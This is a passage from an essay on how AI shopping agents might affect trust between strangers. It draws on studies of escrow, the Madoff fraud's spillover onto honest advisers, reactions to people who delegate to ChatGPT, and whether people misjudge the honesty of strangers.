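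How a market introduces protection may matter too. Kuwabara notes that proposing an optional contract can signal distrust. If a buyer's agent demands escrow from one seller, that seller could take offence, but a marketplace that puts every payment in escrow doesn't single anyone out.

Companies often rely on both contracts and good relationships, and Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, describes a debate over how the two affect each other. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, show that trust and enforcement can be complements. Better enforcement may make honest trade possible without guaranteeing it, and people's initial beliefs can then determine whether it happens.

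Suppose a camera marketplace lets buyers add a bonus after a good delivery. Sellers who expect the bonus pack carefully, and buyers who want to keep getting good service pay it. If sellers expect nothing, they take less care, and buyers see no reason to pay. The same tool can therefore work well or fail depending on whether people trust each other, so a loss of trust could make some protections less effective.

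### Practice at judging strangers

Toshio Yamagishi argued that assurance also leaves people less able to judge strangers, because those who deal only with secure, long-standing partners get little practice at telling who is honest. They may avoid strangers altogether. Bohnet, Frey and Huck cite a 1995 study by Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi, which found that trustworthy people were better than untrustworthy ones at predicting whom they could trust. This fits Yamagishi's view if trustworthy people deal with more strangers, but it does not show that practice made them better judges.

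AI agents could provide this kind of assurance in nearly every purchase. A person whose agent had vetted sellers for twenty years might never have had to judge whether a stranger's story made sense, but would still need to do so when choosing a babysitter or a business partner. An agent could help by explaining why it rejected a seller, though many users would not read the explanation.

Other evidence suggests that markets make people fairer. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in 15 societies, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to residents of Missouri. In one experiment, people decided how much of a sum of money to share with an anonymous member of their community. Each society's average offer fell between about a quarter of the money and nearly half. People offered more in societies that bought a larger share of their food instead of growing, gathering or hunting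 it. Offers were roughly 2 to 3 percentage points higher for every additional 20 percentage points of food bought.

This does not prove that markets caused the fairness, because markets may develop more easily in fair-minded societies. The recipients were also anonymous neighbours, not strangers from elsewhere. Still, the results count against the idea that commerce generally makes people selfish.

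Henrich's findings and Yamagishi's argument are compatible if people learn fairness by dealing with others themselves. A farmer who sells vegetables at a market meets customers, hears their complaints and has a reputation to protect. Someone whose AI agent buys the vegetables gets the same food without dealing with anyone. Growth in trade through AI agents might therefore increase fairness less than growth in trade between people.

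### How one fraud can hurt honest businesses

Bernard Madoff ran a huge Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. After it collapsed in December 2008, people also withdrew money from investment advisers who had nothing to do with it. In *Trust Busting* (2018), Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker measured these withdrawals using a court list of 10,276 victims and their addresses. They compared advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients lived near few, before and after the fraud came to light.

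Advisers whose clients lived in areas with one standard deviation more Madoff victims per head lost an extra 4.9% of the money they managed. Gurun and colleagues estimate that the scandal caused $363 billion of withdrawals, about 21 times the $17 billion that a court ordered in restitution. The victims' losses account for less than 5% of the withdrawals, so most of the money probably belonged to people Madoff had not robbed.

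At least 27% of the withdrawn money went into banks. Advisers with clients in the affected areas were over 40% more likely to close than comparable firms. The researchers found no sign that the money came back within four years.

The 2008 financial crisis happened at the same time and could also explain these results, because Madoff had targeted older, wealthier Jewish investors, who might have reacted to it differently from other people. Gurun and colleagues accounted for local house prices and compared areas with similar wealth, age and religion, and their results held up. Withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, and the rise in bank deposits faded within about ten miles. This suggests that distrust spread mainly through people who knew each other, though local news may also have contributed.

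Some of this distrust was reasonable. Madoff had been chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, and regulators had missed repeated warnings, so investors had learned that a respected adviser could rob them for years. But moving money to a bank can also be costly. Suppose an investor has $10,000 with an adviser. Over ten years, the investor expects to earn $3,000 more than at a bank if the adviser is honest, but to lose everything if the adviser is a fraud. Staying is worth more on average only if the adviser is more than about 77% likely to be honest. If 99% of advisers are honest, staying is worth $2,870 more on average than leaving, but an investor who now believes that only 70% are honest will leave and give up that gain.

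Advisers who also offered services such as financial planning lost less money. Gurun and colleagues suggest that the extra contact built clients' trust. An AI agent that monitored an adviser's accounts might reassure clients in a different way, by confirming that their investments existed, which Madoff's clients needed more than they needed to like him.

Distrust can also spread from business to government. Gurun and colleagues found in Gallup surveys that confidence in the criminal justice system fell more among people who were more exposed to the fraud, but only among those with degrees or higher incomes. They also cite Giannetti and Wang (2016), who found that when federal authorities took action against fraudulent firms, households in those firms' states became less likely to own shares. Catching cheats may therefore reduce trust for a while, because people learn of frauds they had not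 known about.

The effect of a scam on the victim's own trust is harder to isolate because victims have also lost money, which could make them more cautious even if they thought no worse of other people. In the 113 statements that Madoff's victims sent to the court, the word "trust" appeared 45 times, but people write such statements to describe the harm they suffered. Nosko and Tadelis found that eBay buyers often stay away after a bad purchase, which is better evidence that people blame honest sellers for what a dishonest one did. But buyers can leave a website and still trust strangers in general.

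### How people treat someone who uses AI

AI agents might affect trust even if they never cheat anyone. For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had 2,905 people play five games for money. In some cases, ChatGPT decided for the other player, a real person who still received the winnings.

| | Other player decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
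|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other side | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated when it paid only if both did | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most common answer when both sides gained by matching | 69% | 60% |

People also gave back about 8% less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. Caution could explain the lower trust if players expected ChatGPT to be less generous, but it cannot explain why people gave back less, because they already had the money and faced no risk from the other side. In a later questionnaire, they reported caring less about equality when AI decided for the other person. If people treat real buyers and sellers the same way, someone who sends an agent to shop may be treated less honestly than someone who shops in person.

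Telling players that ChatGPT was following the other person's stated preferences did not restore the lost earnings. But when players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate. People also delegated slightly more often when they could hide it, 41% of the time compared with 38%. Requiring agents to identify themselves would give buyers and sellers useful information, but it could also make them treat each other worse.

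People can resent others' use of AI enough to pay to punish it. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, recruited 491 people in Britain to judge workers who had earned a £1 bonus by counting symbols in pictures. Some of these workers had used an AI model's answers, which the rules allowed. Each judge had 40p and could destroy 5p of the workers' bonuses for every 1p spent. The judges gained nothing by doing so, yet on average they destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI for every answer.

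Workers who said they had not used AI lost more than workers whom the experimenters had observed not using it. Judges had some reason to doubt these statements, since anyone could make them, but their doubt also cost honest workers money. The stakes were small, and each judge made 13 decisions about different amounts of AI use, which may have drawn the judges' attention to AI. People might also mind AI less when it finds them a camera than when it helps someone get a bonus for effort.

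*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 492 people. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. As in Dvorak and colleagues' games, people's reactions depended on what they thought they were dealing with. This gives fraudsters a reason to hide their use of AI, and people who discover the deception may become warier of friendly strangers.

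AI could also influence whom people regard as trustworthy. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) tested how 21 language models judged more than 40,000 fictitious decisions about whether to cooperate, and used a mathematical model to explore the long-term effects. If an agent lowers the reputation of anyone who refuses to cooperate, for example, it will penalise people who refuse to deal with known cheats. Those people will have less reason to shun cheats, and cheating will become safer.

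### When less trust is a loss

Surveys do not yet show whether AI has made people less trusting. In 1972, 46% of Americans told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted. The share had fallen to 34% by 2018, before ChatGPT, and the Pew Research Center found the same share in 2023–24. Even a sharp fall since ChatGPT's release would be hard to attribute to AI, because politics, crime and the economy also affect trust, and most people gained access to chatbots at about the same time. A study like the one on Madoff could provide better evidence by comparing trust in places where AI-assisted scams had many victims with trust in similar places where they had few.

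A fall in trust can also be harmless. If the share of honest sellers drops from 99% to 97% and buyers notice, their beliefs have become more accurate. Lower trust does harm when people underestimate others' honesty by enough to turn down good deals. If 97% of sellers are honest, a camera buyer who thinks the figure is 90% is too pessimistic but still buys, while one who thinks it is 70% refuses and misses out on an average gain of about $26.

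People may already be too pessimistic about strangers. The *World Happiness Report 2025* found that lost wallets were returned about twice as often as people expected. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* reports experiments in which people erred in both directions, trusting too much when the other person was unlikely to repay them and too little when repayment was likely. They often did not look at how much the other person could gain by cheating.

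In the same experiments, people responded more to changes in what they could win or lose than to comparable changes in the chance of being treated honestly. A refund may therefore do more to bring back nervous buyers than telling them fraud is rare. If a guarantee lowers required trust to 25%, even the buyer who thinks only 70% of sellers are honest will buy the camera. That buyer could remain just as suspicious of a new neighbour who offers to look after their children, since no refund could make up for a bad choice there.
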